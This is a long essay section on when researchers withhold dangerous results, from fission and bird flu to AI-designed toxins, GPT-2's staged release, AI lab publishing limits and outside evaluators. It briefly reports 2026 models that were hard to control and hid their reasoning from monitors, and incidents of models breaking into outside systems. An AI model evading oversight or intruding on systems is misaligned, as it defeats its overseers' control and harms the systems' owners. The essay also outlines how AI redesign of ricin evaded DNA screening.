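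Even the majority asked that the paper leave out some extra information that Fouchier had given them, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). The government accepted the board's advice in April, and both papers were out by June. The pause on experiments lasted longer. The researchers extended it by almost eight months and ended it a year after announcing it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

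Scientists have reason to make a result sound dramatic when they announce it and manageable when they want permission to publish. Fouchier called his virus one of the most dangerous anyone could make, then gave the board clarifications that helped reassure most of its members. The clarifications may well have been accurate, but these incentives are a good reason not to leave judgements about danger to authors alone.

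### AI-designed toxins

Companies that make DNA to order check each request against known toxins and viruses. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used freely available AI tools to rewrite the sequence of ricin, a potent poison, while trying to preserve the protein's shape. Nearly all of the thousands of versions passed the companies' checks. Nobody made the proteins, so it is not known how many would have been poisonous.

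When Horvitz showed the work to a White House biosecurity official, the official advised him, "You probably don't want to distribute this", according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The official did not order him to withhold it. Horvitz's team borrowed a practice from computer security, in which researchers keep quiet about a flaw until the software's makers have repaired it. The screening companies could detect the rewritten ricin within a week or two. The team then tested 72 toxins and viral proteins, and in July 2024 described the flaw and the repair to an association of more than 40 DNA synthesis companies and other organisations in ten countries.

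Deciding what to publish took much longer, between a year and a half and nearly two years by Wittmann's estimate in Microsoft Research's *More AI-resilient biosecurity with the Paraphrase Project* (2025), a podcast with four of the paper's authors. Some of the experts they consulted thought nobody should ever share such information, while others thought defences were impossible without it. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for others to reproduce, and reviewers wanted details that the authors had left out.

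*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* came out in *Science* in October 2025. To decide what to publish, its authors compared each item with what an attacker could already do using public tools. They published anything that added no risk, so the paper contains a good deal that an earlier draft, posted in December 2024, did not. They restricted three kinds of material, in increasing order of danger: the rewritten sequences, those sequences with a record of which ones the screening software had caught, and the computer code.

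The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation, handles requests for the restricted material. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides. As Horvitz (2025) explains in *When AI Meets Biology*, successful applicants sign agreements that include a promise not to pass the material on. IBBIS tells unsuccessful applicants why it refused them, and they can reply. The rules also provide for releasing the material if the risk falls, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

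The authors no longer decide who sees their data, but the committee is not wholly independent of them. The authors chose what to restrict, Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system, and one author, Tessa Alexanian, is IBBIS's technical lead. A scientist who wants to show that the paper is wrong has to ask IBBIS for the restricted data. Giving reasons for refusals helps, though outsiders would learn more if IBBIS also published how many requests it refuses.

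The restriction can't stop skilled people anywhere from rebuilding the method with public tools, and the team did not expect it to. Jacob Beal, who worked on the repair, said in Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) that there is no point in putting a door behind someone "already in the room". Controlled access can only slow down people with less skill. It is also hard to tell whether it has worked, because a recipient who passed on the files would probably do so secretly. The idea has still spread, and Carter and Butchello (2026) propose similar controls on the tools themselves in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*.

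### When researchers accepted restraint

| | Who judged the danger | Was credit protected? | Did rivals abroad comply? | Did the restriction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Each laboratory for itself | Yes, by submission date | British agreed, French refused | No, it collapsed within weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | A committee of American scientists | Yes, by submission date | Those in countries at war had already stopped publishing | Yes, until 1946 |
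| Bird flu, 2011–12 | A government advisory board, then an international meeting | Largely, since the conclusions would have appeared | The leading laboratories joined the pause, but the meeting rejected removing details | The pause did, the removal of details did not |
| Toxins, 2025 | The authors, then a committee for each request | Yes, by publication in *Science* | Screening companies cooperated, but anyone could rebuild the method | Too early to tell |

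Protecting credit made it easier for scientists to withhold results but did not ensure that they would. Weisskopf offered Joliot-Curie much the same protection in 1939 that Breit offered Americans in 1940. The French didn't trust the other laboratories to keep the pact, and a submission date on an unpublished paper would not have helped them raise money. In 1940 Americans had less reason to fear foreign competitors, since physicists in the countries at war were already silent and Joliot-Curie's colleagues had fled to England.

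Secrecy is also harder to maintain when more people must agree to it. Suppose five laboratories have the same dangerous result and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet. The chance that all five do so is about 59 per cent (0.9⁵). With ten laboratories it is about 35 per cent. The laboratory least worried about the danger therefore decides for everyone, as Joliot-Curie's did in 1939. Breit's committee avoided this problem within the United States because a few editors controlled nearly all the journals where a physicist could publish.

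Researchers accepted restrictions more readily when other scientists could still use the work. Breit circulated withheld papers to a limited number of physicists, and IBBIS can give the toxin data to people who build screening software. In 2012 no such arrangement existed, so officials had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost nobody. All 18 voting members of the NSABB, including the six who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, said such an arrangement was badly needed.

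Disagreement about the danger was harder to overcome. Fermi and Szilard disagreed in 1939 over how to treat a small chance of disaster, a question that further experiments could not settle. Lawrence changed his mind because of German victories, not new physics. The bird flu experts could have learned more about Fouchier's virus only by doing more experiments with it, which the pause forbade. Horvitz's advisers disagreed just as sharply, but the authors could publish most of the paper without settling the argument because they restricted only the items most useful to an attacker.

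None of these cases shows many scientists permanently giving up credit to prevent harm, which would be the clearest evidence that they put safety ahead of their own interests. Szilard came closest, since he withheld his reactor paper before anyone had promised to publish it later, though the journal had a record of it. Anderson risked more by withholding his thesis, because he had no reputation yet. Fermi's conduct is harder to explain by self-interest. He thought secrecy was wrong, at first thought the danger remote, and had a rival in Paris, yet he withheld the neutron papers when his colleagues outvoted him and the carbon figure when Pegram asked him to.

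## What machine learning researchers think should be shared

Machine learning researchers often post their papers online as preprints, before referees have approved them, and their leading conferences let anyone read accepted papers for free. Many also share their code. But in 2019 they began to argue about whether some of their systems were too dangerous to release, much as physicists and virologists had argued about publishing some of their own results.

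### Free papers and optional code

In 2001 the editors of a subscription journal, *Machine Learning*, resigned and founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which is free to read. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) describes what happened when the publisher Springer Nature announced another subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Researchers circulated a statement promising not to write, review or edit for it. About 3,000 people, mostly academic computer scientists, had signed by 15 May 2018, according to a *Science* report excerpted by Price (2018), in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?*

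The signatories also objected to journals that are free to read but charge authors. Boing Boing's *Thousands of prominent AI researchers tell Nature* (2018) reprints their argument that the field's main conferences charged neither readers nor authors, so a closed journal would be a step backwards. Thomas Dietterich, who promoted the boycott, wanted to help scientists with little money. The journal replied that it could coexist with free outlets and would connect different fields.

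Mulkay had doubted that scientists enforce the duty to share, but here thousands of them tried to. They sacrificed little by giving up the chance to publish under the *Nature* name, because they already had prestigious conferences to publish in and benefited from papers they could read for free.

Researchers are much less consistent about sharing code, which the boycott did not cover. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, checked papers from five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found published code for 40 to 50 per cent of them, depending on the conference. The proportion fell markedly at all five in 2025, and at two of them it had been falling since 2023. The share of papers with a downloadable trained model also fell, though less sharply. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) reports that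 39 per cent of papers on models trained on satellite images came without the trained model.

Most of the five conferences encourage authors to submit code but don't require it. Papers with code received more than twice as many citations on average as papers without, perhaps because better papers are more likely to come with code. If the code itself attracted the citations, researchers who wanted credit would have a strong reason to publish it, yet about half don't.

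### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can then write text of its own. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model had 1.5 billion parameters, or learned numbers, and was trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code.

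OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam or abusive posts in bulk. It knew that some researchers could build a copy, but thought withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the risks. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

In May, OpenAI adopted a plan called staged release, in which it would publish progressively larger versions and study the effects of each, while partner institutions examined bigger ones in private. The public versions grew from 124 million parameters in February to 355 million in May and 774 million in August. Nobody can take back a model that other people have downloaded, so starting with a small version let OpenAI decide later whether to release the larger ones.

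### The objections

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* recounts that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement, and that the researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew had. Headlines then described an AI too dangerous to release, although OpenAI had only been unsure whether it was safe. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said part of the aim was to discuss how to judge such risks. The complaint about publicity was fair, but an organisation that sincerely wanted a public debate would also have briefed journalists.

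Others objected that secrecy would hurt research. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that scientists need to be able to check extraordinary claims, and that the field had grown quickly because people could build on one another's code. He also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and end this culture of sharing. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did withhold the larger versions of Grover, their own text generator. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* presents this as evidence that laboratories can coordinate on safety.

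Hugh Zhang accepted secrecy for weapons, because knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it. But he argued that fake text and pictures mostly fool people who don't expect them, so the best defence is to show everyone what the technology can do. He thought Photoshop had done little harm because people knew what it could do. He also thought a short delay might be sensible if OpenAI committed to a release date. Cornell University researchers working with OpenAI found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show, as a propagandist would. The result doesn't show whether a warning would have protected the readers, and Zhang's argument depends on that.

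The objection that withholding GPT-2 was futile grew stronger in August, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had not worked on language models before, released a full-size copy. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reports results similar to OpenAI's on most tests. The team also had to rebuild the dataset, which people were still downloading nearly 500,000 times a month four years later, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

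Cohen also said in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI later found that detectors trained on text from larger models were more accurate, which partly supported his claim.

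But copying GPT-2 was harder than the Brown result suggests. Connor Leahy trained a model of the same size on at least as much hardware, and it performed far worse. In *Addendum* he reports that it scored 43.8 on one standard test of prediction, where lower is better, while GPT-2 scored 18.7. He blamed differences in his training setup and said he hadn't had all the details of what OpenAI did. After discussing it with other people, he decided not to release the model, partly because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better one.

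OpenAI had said from the start that others were able to copy GPT-2. It was trying to slow them down, as General Groves had done with the atomic bomb, so the copies don't prove that its policy was pointless. The public had to wait about six months for a full-size model, and whether that delay did any good depends on what people would have done with the model in that time.

### What happened on full release

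OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by then, though OpenAI couldn't know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But the full model's text was only slightly more convincing than that of the next-largest version, released in August. Readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. Other developers had already built larger models.

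OpenAI probably overestimated the danger of this model, since the Brown copy had been public for months without any known harm. The researcher Delip Rao, quoted by Gizmodo, complained that people had used the words "too dangerous" without much thought or experimentation. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staged release had achieved little because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it set a useful precedent. If she was right, it gave researchers practice at making a difficult decision while the stakes were low.

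### Which parts must be public

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences. The survey ran in September and October 2019, after the Brown students had released their copy and before OpenAI released the full model. Of the 3,030 people they wrote to, 524 (17 per cent) answered at least some of the questions. Each respondent rated how important it was to share three parts of research, chosen at random from seven, on a scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time".

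Eighty-four per cent of respondents said a high-level description of the methods "must be shared every time", but only 22 per cent said this about the trained model. Respondents thought researchers should almost always share results and detailed descriptions of methods too, but on average they wanted the sharing of code, training data and trained models to be encouraged, not required. Most leading conferences treat code in roughly the same way.

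These researchers therefore supported sharing findings and ideas, which Merton had in mind, much more firmly than sharing the things other people need to use them. A description often isn't enough to check a result. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite Edward Raff's attempt to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5 per cent of them, and the rate rose to 85 per cent when the authors helped.

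Self-interest explains part of this pattern. A description of a method earns its author credit, while a trained model mostly saves rivals time and money. But most respondents were academics, who would have gained from free use of models that companies had paid to train, so self-interest might have led them to demand those models. They may have thought it unfair to demand something so expensive, or worried about private data or misuse. The 22 per cent also excludes respondents who chose the next answer down, that researchers needed "a very strong reason" to withhold a model.

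Zhang and colleagues also asked whether institutions should review the ethical implications of potentially harmful work before publishing it. They specified a discussion of at least an hour, involving the senior authors, that could lead to parts of the work staying unpublished. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents agreed, though only 20 per cent agreed strongly. If the same proportions held among people who answered both questions, at least 43 per cent (84 + 59 − 100) supported such reviews and also thought that researchers must always describe their methods in outline. These views are compatible because a laboratory can describe how a model works without releasing it.

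Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly in what they thought people should share. But at most about 80 industry researchers rated each item, so the survey could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. It also covered only people who had published at these conferences, so it probably left out many whose employers didn't allow papers. This result is therefore only weak evidence that moving to a company leaves a researcher's beliefs unchanged.

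These opinions date from 2019, and the largest survey since then did not measure whether they had changed. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses collected in the summer of 2024, but concentrated on risks and benefits. Asked for their biggest worry, about 11 per cent of researchers named malicious use, the most common answer, and 4 per cent named the concentration of power in a few companies. Malicious use is a reason to withhold models and concentrated power is a reason to release them, but the figures don't show how researchers would weigh the two.

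Some academics now ask for more than the 2019 respondents did. Many developers offer "open-weight" models, which anyone can download but which may come without the training data or code. In *Open-weight models aren't enough*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the institute's James Landay argues that science and society need fully open models.

### Models that employees fear to release

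In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. She relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some employees wanted to keep future models for use inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. She doesn't give the share of employees who held either view, so her findings can't be compared with the percentages from 2019.

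OpenAI had mainly worried about what people would do with GPT-2. The employees in 2026 worried about the models themselves, which had become hard to control in tests and sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Keeping such a model inside the company removes only part of the danger. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

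A company that keeps its best model to itself gains a research tool that nobody else has, so outsiders can't easily tell whether its motive is caution or advantage. Employees who want training to stop are more convincing, because a halt would hurt their employer and the value of any shares they own. Some of them told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

Both companies have nevertheless published results from models they withhold. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. The part a developer publishes determines what outsiders can do.

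| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The method, without the trained model | Try to rebuild the model, if they can afford to | GPT-2 in February 2019 |
| The trained model, without its data | Run, test and adapt it, but not see what it learned from | Many open-weight models |
| Only what the model produced | Check the product, if it can be checked | The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

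Without access to a model, mathematicians can still check a proof it found, but they can't try the model on their own problems or find out how often it fails. Most of the researchers surveyed in 2019 would probably have accepted a company keeping the model private, but they would have been much less willing to accept its refusal to describe, even in outline, how it built the model.

Fear of misuse is also a better reason to withhold a model than to withhold a paper about it, because a reader of the paper has to train a new model first. Two students did so in 2019. The more a model costs to train, the fewer people can reproduce it from a paper, and those who can are mostly rival companies and governments. Keeping an expensive model's method secret therefore hinders competitors much more than spammers.

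## How AI companies offered researchers freedom to publish and then narrowed it

In 2016 technology companies were hiring AI researchers away from universities, and several offered them the right to keep publishing. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, FAIR, told Business Insider that this was how he attracted the best people. At FAIR, he said, publishing was "not just a possibility, it's a requirement". He argued that scientists build careers on their intellectual influence, so an employer who stopped them from discussing their work would "basically ruin their career".

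Apple had banned its researchers from publishing, to keep future products secret. According to Fortune (2016), the ban hurt recruitment and made some people doubt that Apple was at the forefront of AI. In October 2016 Apple hired Russ Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Jack Clark of OpenAI asked on Twitter whether the company would now publish papers. "Otherwise their gain is the world's loss," he wrote (Fortune, 2016). In December Salakhutdinov, by then Apple's director of AI research, told the field's main conference, in Barcelona, that Apple would publish. SiliconANGLE reported that he wanted to attract and keep talented people. Apple published its first AI paper that month.

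Apple's managers had good reasons to keep secrets, but they gave in because researchers preferred to work elsewhere. This is fairly strong evidence that researchers cared about publishing, but it doesn't show why. LeCun's explanation was about careers, which is unsurprising because he was describing how he recruits.

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, drew academics with open-ended research and became famous for results it made public, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. OpenAI's founders promised the most when they announced the company in December 2015, saying they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world.

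### A founder's private explanation

Three weeks after that announcement, one of the founders, Ilya Sutskever, explained the policy to another, Elon Musk, in an email of 2 January 2016 reproduced by the website Internal Tech Emails. Sutskever was responding to an article about a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in what AI can do. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, giving everything away would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

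He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the technology once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". But he thought sharing everything was "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup".

The public learned of this exchange in March 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI. The company released the emails to show he had understood that its mission did not require giving the technology away (OpenAI, 2024). The main text of its post ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment, but VentureBeat printed the whole sentence from the copies of the emails that OpenAI had posted.

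The email is unusually good evidence of one person's reasons, because Sutskever was writing to a colleague and had no need to impress job applicants. He treated openness as a way to attract staff, much as Stern's wage study would suggest, and expected to withdraw it. But he gave safety as the reason for withdrawing it when OpenAI had nothing to sell, which counts against the suspicion that the company invented the safety argument later to excuse commercial secrecy. However, OpenAI selected the emails it released in order to win a lawsuit, so they may not represent what the other founders thought.

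The researchers who joined OpenAI had read the announcement but not the email. Some may have joined because they believed in openness, not knowing that at least one founder already regarded the company's openness as temporary.

### Selling GPT-4 without describing it

By 2023 OpenAI was selling access to its models. In March it released GPT-4 with a technical report that covered the model's test scores and risks but left out its size, the hardware, the training data and the training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. It had published the method for GPT-2 while withholding the trained model, but with GPT-4 it let anyone pay to use the model and kept the method secret.

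Most researchers in the 2019 survey wanted authors to always describe their methods in outline. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard type of language model, and that the company had trained it to predict the next word and then adjusted it using people's feedback. This arguably met that standard, but it told other researchers almost nothing they didn't already assume.

Either of OpenAI's reasons might have been enough, so we can't tell which was decisive. The competitive reason applies to every developer. Tech Brew (2025), reporting on a study by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted the argument that competitors can pick up "any sort of inch" a company gives them. This gives companies a reason to let even their existing documentation go out of date. The group warned that policymakers and outside experts need technical detail to understand models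 used in fields such as healthcare and defence.

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which added questions and companies. The scores also do not measure what employees may publish, since a company can let its staff write about many things while hiding how it trained its main product.

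Meta, formerly Facebook, fell from 60 to 31. From 2023 it had let outsiders download its Llama models, but it released Llama 4 in 2025 without a technical paper. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start a company. He had also disagreed with Meta about the direction of AI research, so his departure was not simply a protest about publishing.

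### DeepMind's embargo

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to the summary in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), DeepMind now held some papers back for six months and required researchers to get several approvals. The embargo applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

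Three former DeepMind scientists said the company was reluctant to release studies that would help competitors or show weaknesses in Gemini, Google's main AI model, compared with its rivals. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing and was balancing this against its strategic and competitive interests.

Hiding a product's weaknesses from its users is much worse than hiding a useful technique from competitors. Neither has much to do with preventing misuse, so self-interest explains DeepMind's restrictions, as the scientists described them, more easily than it explains OpenAI's silence about GPT-4.

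An embargo also hurts the researcher more than the company. If there is a 10 per cent chance each month that a rival somewhere publishes the same result, the chance over six months is about 47 per cent (1 − 0.9⁶). DeepMind can use the technique in Gemini during that time either way, but the researcher may lose the credit. The reports of DeepMind's rules mention no equivalent of the original submission dates that protected physicists whose fission papers were withheld in 1940.

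Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind's decision ended "an era of openness and collaboration". She found it hard to imagine the company releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. DeepMind had already become less open about AlphaFold. In May 2024 it published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code, and it did not release the code to academics until that November, after many scientists had protested. Outside scientists had thus enforced a norm of sharing, though they wanted the code for their own research.

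### Economists at OpenAI

OpenAI's dispute with its economists was over research that would have been little use to anyone building a rival model. Tom Cunningham left its economic research team in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member left around the same time. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) gives this account, based on reporting by WIRED.

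WIRED's anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on the economic harm AI might cause, such as job losses, and preferred favourable results. One recent OpenAI report had found that the company's AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the company's position in an internal message after Cunningham left. He wrote that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects, but that it was also putting AI into the world and so was expected to "take agency for the outcomes". This may be a request that researchers propose solutions along with bad news. It could also justify withholding almost any finding that makes the company look bad, because a company can always say it is still working out how to respond.

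Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said when he left in October 2024 that it had become "hard for me to publish" on everything he thought important. He and Cunningham gave up jobs at one of the most sought-after employers in the world, partly over what they could publish. Their departures come closer than surveys can to showing that researchers will make sacrifices for openness. But they worked on policy and economics, where reputations depend heavily on seeming independent, so staying might also have damaged their careers. Nobody has published a count of OpenAI researchers who met the same limits and stayed.

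### What outside evaluators may publish

In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators published.

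The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An evaluator who is selected by a company and can work for only one at a time has less bargaining power than a Renaissance scholar who could choose among several courts.

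Reuters' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, also reports the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it removed only secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

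Money is another constraint. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic was paying the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better.

In October Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some of it, such as information about training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. METR would see the evidence and publish its own conclusions.

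METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first result, came out on 5 November and examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

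Anthropic's reason, like OpenAI's in 2023, serves both safety and competition. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast has a reason not to help other developers go faster, and so does anyone who wants to stay ahead of them.

Readers of METR's assessment cannot see some of the evidence behind it, like readers of the 1982 report on university science, which based one finding on secret intelligence. But METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. Publishing evidence is most useful when experts might read it differently. Cotra (2026) had made a similar argument in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She wrote that the science of losing control over AI was so young that auditors had no settled methods to apply, and that nobody could develop safety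 standards by relying on "opaque judgment".

### Where DeepMind's researchers went

If researchers cared enough about publishing, a company that restricted it should have lost staff to less secretive employers. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where technical staff work, used public information to follow 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Its figures, published in August 2026, seem at first to show DeepMind losing staff in this way.

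Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind's share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Worldwide, it gained about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, and his researchers said the rules "may have" weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions.

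The drop in DeepMind's share of hires is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company's share can shrink when others grow. If DeepMind hired 49 of 100 people in the first period and 49 of 263 in the second, its share would fall from 49 to 18.6 per cent. Since 2022, OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97 per cent a year and Anthropic's by 152 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for DeepMind.

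The fall from 12 arrivals per departure to two is harder to explain this way, because the ratio compares DeepMind's arrivals only with its own departures. But the figure of 12 comes from a quarter almost two years before anyone reported the new publication rules. ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022, and Google was already turning DeepMind towards products.

Of the people who left in the year to August 2026, 60 per cent went to three companies that also limit what they disclose.

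| Destination | Share of DeepMind leavers | Arrivals per departure there, 2025 | Examples of what the company withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 22 | Training and computing details, and most of the key evidence in METR's assessment |
| Meta | 21% | 3 | A technical paper on Llama 4 |
| OpenAI | 14% | 5.7 | GPT-4's training methods and, by Cunningham's account, unwelcome economic findings |

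Anthropic publishes a good deal of safety research, so a DeepMind safety researcher might have gained some freedom by moving there, but someone who wanted to publish new ways of training large models would have gained little. One of Anthropic's founders was Clark, who had worried in 2016 about what the world would lose if Apple kept its new hire's work secret.

The five current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons for the departures. They mentioned large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not yet gone public. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

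That complaint is more about choosing problems than about publishing the answers. Stern couldn't separate the freedom to choose problems from the freedom to publish in his study of biologists' pay, and they are just as hard to separate at DeepMind, which narrowed both at about the same time. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the people who wrote the AlphaFold2 paper, some of them to Gemini. Thirteen of the paper's 29 named authors have left the company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work, went to Anthropic in June.

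Some of the other 40 per cent of leavers founded companies, and a few of these founders now recruit researchers by promising openness, as FAIR and OpenAI did a decade ago. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024 and founded Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build models that anyone can download. Laskin said, however, that the company would keep most of its training data and methods private. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has promised to publish papers and release code.

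A young company loses little by offering openness, because it has few secrets worth much to competitors, and the offer can help it recruit researchers when it can't easily match Meta's salaries. Sutskever reasoned the same way in 2016, so researchers who join these companies might reasonably ask what will happen to the promise once there is a product to protect. Mukherjee and Stern's model of successive generations offers some hope, since researchers gain more from publishing if they expect others to publish too. But a few small companies may not be enough to create that expectation.

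### What researchers used their influence for

AI researchers were in a strong position to resist the new limits. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for the best of them had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies feared losing them. These researchers could presumably have demanded the right to publish.

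Researchers used their influence mainly on safety and politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, abandoned a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers, and the company later supported a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition to slow the pace of AI development. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

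None of these campaigns was for the right to publish research. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI companies now have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. LeCun made a similar argument about publishing in 2016.

Publishing may have mattered less to researchers than their employers once believed. Someone who could have had both a fortune and the right to publish, and asked only for the fortune, probably didn't value publishing much. But the employees who signed the petition had another reason to accept secrecy, because a paper describing a better training method would speed up the race they wanted to slow. Szilard made a similar choice when he held back his own reactor paper. Those who pressed for the transparency and auditing laws did want more disclosure about the dangers of the models, though not necessarily about how to build them.

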